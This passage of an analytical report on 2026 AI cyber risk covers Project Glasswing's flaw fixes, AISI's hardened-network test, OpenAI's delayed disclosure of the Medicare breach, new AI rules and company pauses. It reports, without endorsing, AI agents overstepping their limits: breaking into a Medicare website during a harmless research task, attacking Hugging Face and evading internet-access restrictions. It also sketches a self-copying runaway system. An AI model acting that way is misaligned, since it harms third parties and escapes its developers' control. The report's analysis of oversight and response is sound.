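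The maintainers had fixed 75 of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported, or 14 percent. If the remaining flaws prove genuine at the same rate as those already checked, Mythos Preview had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, of which about 2 percent had been fixed. Anthropic expected many more fixes, since most reports were recent and maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average.

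Companies did better with their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and businesses using another Anthropic tool fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could fix these flaws because they had paid staff and didn't have to persuade anyone else to make the changes. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting people to install the fixes.

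The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the security flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details, since attackers could use them before the flaws were fixed, but this meant outsiders couldn't check how much the programme had achieved.

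Even the number of repairs doesn't measure how many attacks they prevented. A repair helps only the people who install it, and an attacker may need only one remaining flaw. Anthropic gave a single example of a prevented loss, in which the model helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

In October, so many critical flaws became public within days that people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thought this was when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize. He also saw the strain on emergency response teams as a sign that "the system" was working, because more people were trying to repair the internet. He could be right about both, but judging whether defenders were winning requires knowing how often attackers used a flaw before its fix was widely installed, which a count of published flaws doesn't show.

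### A better-defended network

The simulated network that Mythos Preview had taken over in April was small and weakly defended. AISI then built a harder one, Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberate way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, reports that both models took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

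The attacks were also cheap. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

The test overstated the danger. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI intended. The result doesn't show that either model could defeat a well-staffed security team. However, the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

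OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one could match it between January and April 2027. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to deal with flaws within hours, take offline any systems they can't protect, and practise keeping essential services running during an attack. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new. The tools already existed, and organizations had to adopt them faster.

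Maintainers in Project Glasswing needed two weeks to fix a serious flaw, long enough for GPT-6.2 Astra to complete more than 20 typical runs one after another. The comparison is rough, because writing a fix takes longer than installing one. But it suggests that the time people need to write and install fixes limits their defences more than any shortage of advice does.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an AI agent the harmless task of researching public spending on medicine. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and messages that the government released in November:

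| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the website |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident while reviewing old runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff found the email almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | They confirmed the weakness and took the website offline |
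| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach |

The damage was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the website as an old system holding summary statistics. But for a while nobody knew the damage was small, and Australia's defences would have had the same gaps if the agent had reached something important.

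The website stayed online for 88 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the incident and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. Australian officials then took five days to read the email, check it and act. An instant response to the email would have saved only five days, but the officials could have saved nearly all 88 if they had detected the break-in themselves.

In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Australian government might not have discovered the breach of its health portal without the company's email, although he said the breach was "not super-sophisticated". He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts, but that it should have told those affected much sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also criticized the delay and, according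 to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

Australia had opened its AI Safety Institute early in 2026, but the institute didn't hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email. The security staff had rated the incident as low impact and concentrated on repairing the website. That would be reasonable for an ordinary software fault, but an AI agent that works around refusals may have done the same elsewhere, and the institute had the expertise to ask whether it had. By the time of the inquiry, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents.

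OpenAI eventually came forward, which a criminal or an AI system that had escaped its developer's control would not have done. The case is therefore closer to a best-case scenario than to a test of how Australia would cope with a hostile system.

### Laws and promises

Australia responded quickly once the breach was public. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Albanese announced binding rules and a new regulator on 10 November. Developers of the most advanced AI would have to maintain security, allow independent testing and report incidents rapidly. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. But *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, notes that there was no draft law, starting date or definition of which companies the rules would cover.

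Other governments were further ahead:

| Measure | Is it binding? | Position |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | Yes | Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose AI, test their models and fine them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
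| Australia's planned rules | They would be | The government expects to introduce a law in 2027 |
| White House accord | No | Six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026 |

The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The signatories could start immediately, without waiting for a legislature, but they could also stop at any time, and they have the most reason to do so when a competitor is catching up.

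It is too early to judge the binding laws by their results, but the Medicare case suggests what a reporting deadline could change. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident after they determine that one has happened. If a similar rule had covered this breach and the clock had started on 12 August, Australia would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The agent would still have broken in 57 days before that. A deadline shortens the time a company keeps an incident to itself, but not the time before anyone notices it.

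Reporting rules can also discourage companies from searching their records, because they may face penalties for what they find. Australia's review recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. But Piper Alderman points out that the government's announcement didn't limit how officials could use reported information.

### Pauses before and after incidents

Companies can also slow down voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for this in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, developers to coordinate the pace of progress, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Evaluators can warn that a company is moving too fast, but they don't slow it down.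 Slowing down depends on the other two proposals, which no company can carry out alone.

Competition had already weakened one such promise at Anthropic. In February, the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

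The main training pauses of 2026 all came after something went wrong. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its models entered real systems. In September, OpenAI paused much of the remaining work on its most capable models, days after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access.

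The closest thing to a precautionary pause came on 7 August. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stronger controls, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a critical level of ability. OpenAI wasn't responding to anything Astra had done, but it had discovered less than three weeks earlier that its agents were behind the Hugging Face attack, which may well have made it more cautious.

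These pauses show that companies can stop profitable work within days. They are much weaker evidence that companies would stop in time to prevent a disaster, since each company decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. Pausing after an incident works only if people survive the incident and notice it, and OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach only when it reviewed old records.

### Plans for losing control

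The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, expects that safeguards will fail to prevent some incidents. It therefore recommends building society's ability to absorb and recover from them, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure and the institutions that respond to new threats.

It is harder to say how much of this ability a country has. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) suggests that researchers first define the outcome they care about, such as resilience to a particular shock, then identify the capacities likely to affect it and design measures of them. The resulting scores would be more informative than counts of strategies and institutes, but somebody would still have to check them against what happens in real emergencies. Researchers still disagree, for example, about whether pandemic preparedness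 scores, which also seemed sensible, predicted anything.

A plan for loss of control would also differ from a plan for an ordinary cyberattack. In the Medicare case, officials could close the weakness by taking one website offline. If an AI system had copied itself to computers in several countries, officials would need to know who could disconnect those computers. They would need the legal power to order it, and a way to reach their foreign counterparts without using networks that the system might control. They would have to decide beforehand which hospitals, power stations and payment systems must keep running.

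Governments could test parts of their preparation cheaply. For example, an exercise team could send an agency a realistic warning about a runaway AI agent late on a Friday and time how long it takes to reach someone who can disconnect the affected systems. In September, Services Australia found OpenAI's email on a Friday afternoon and began checking it the following Monday.
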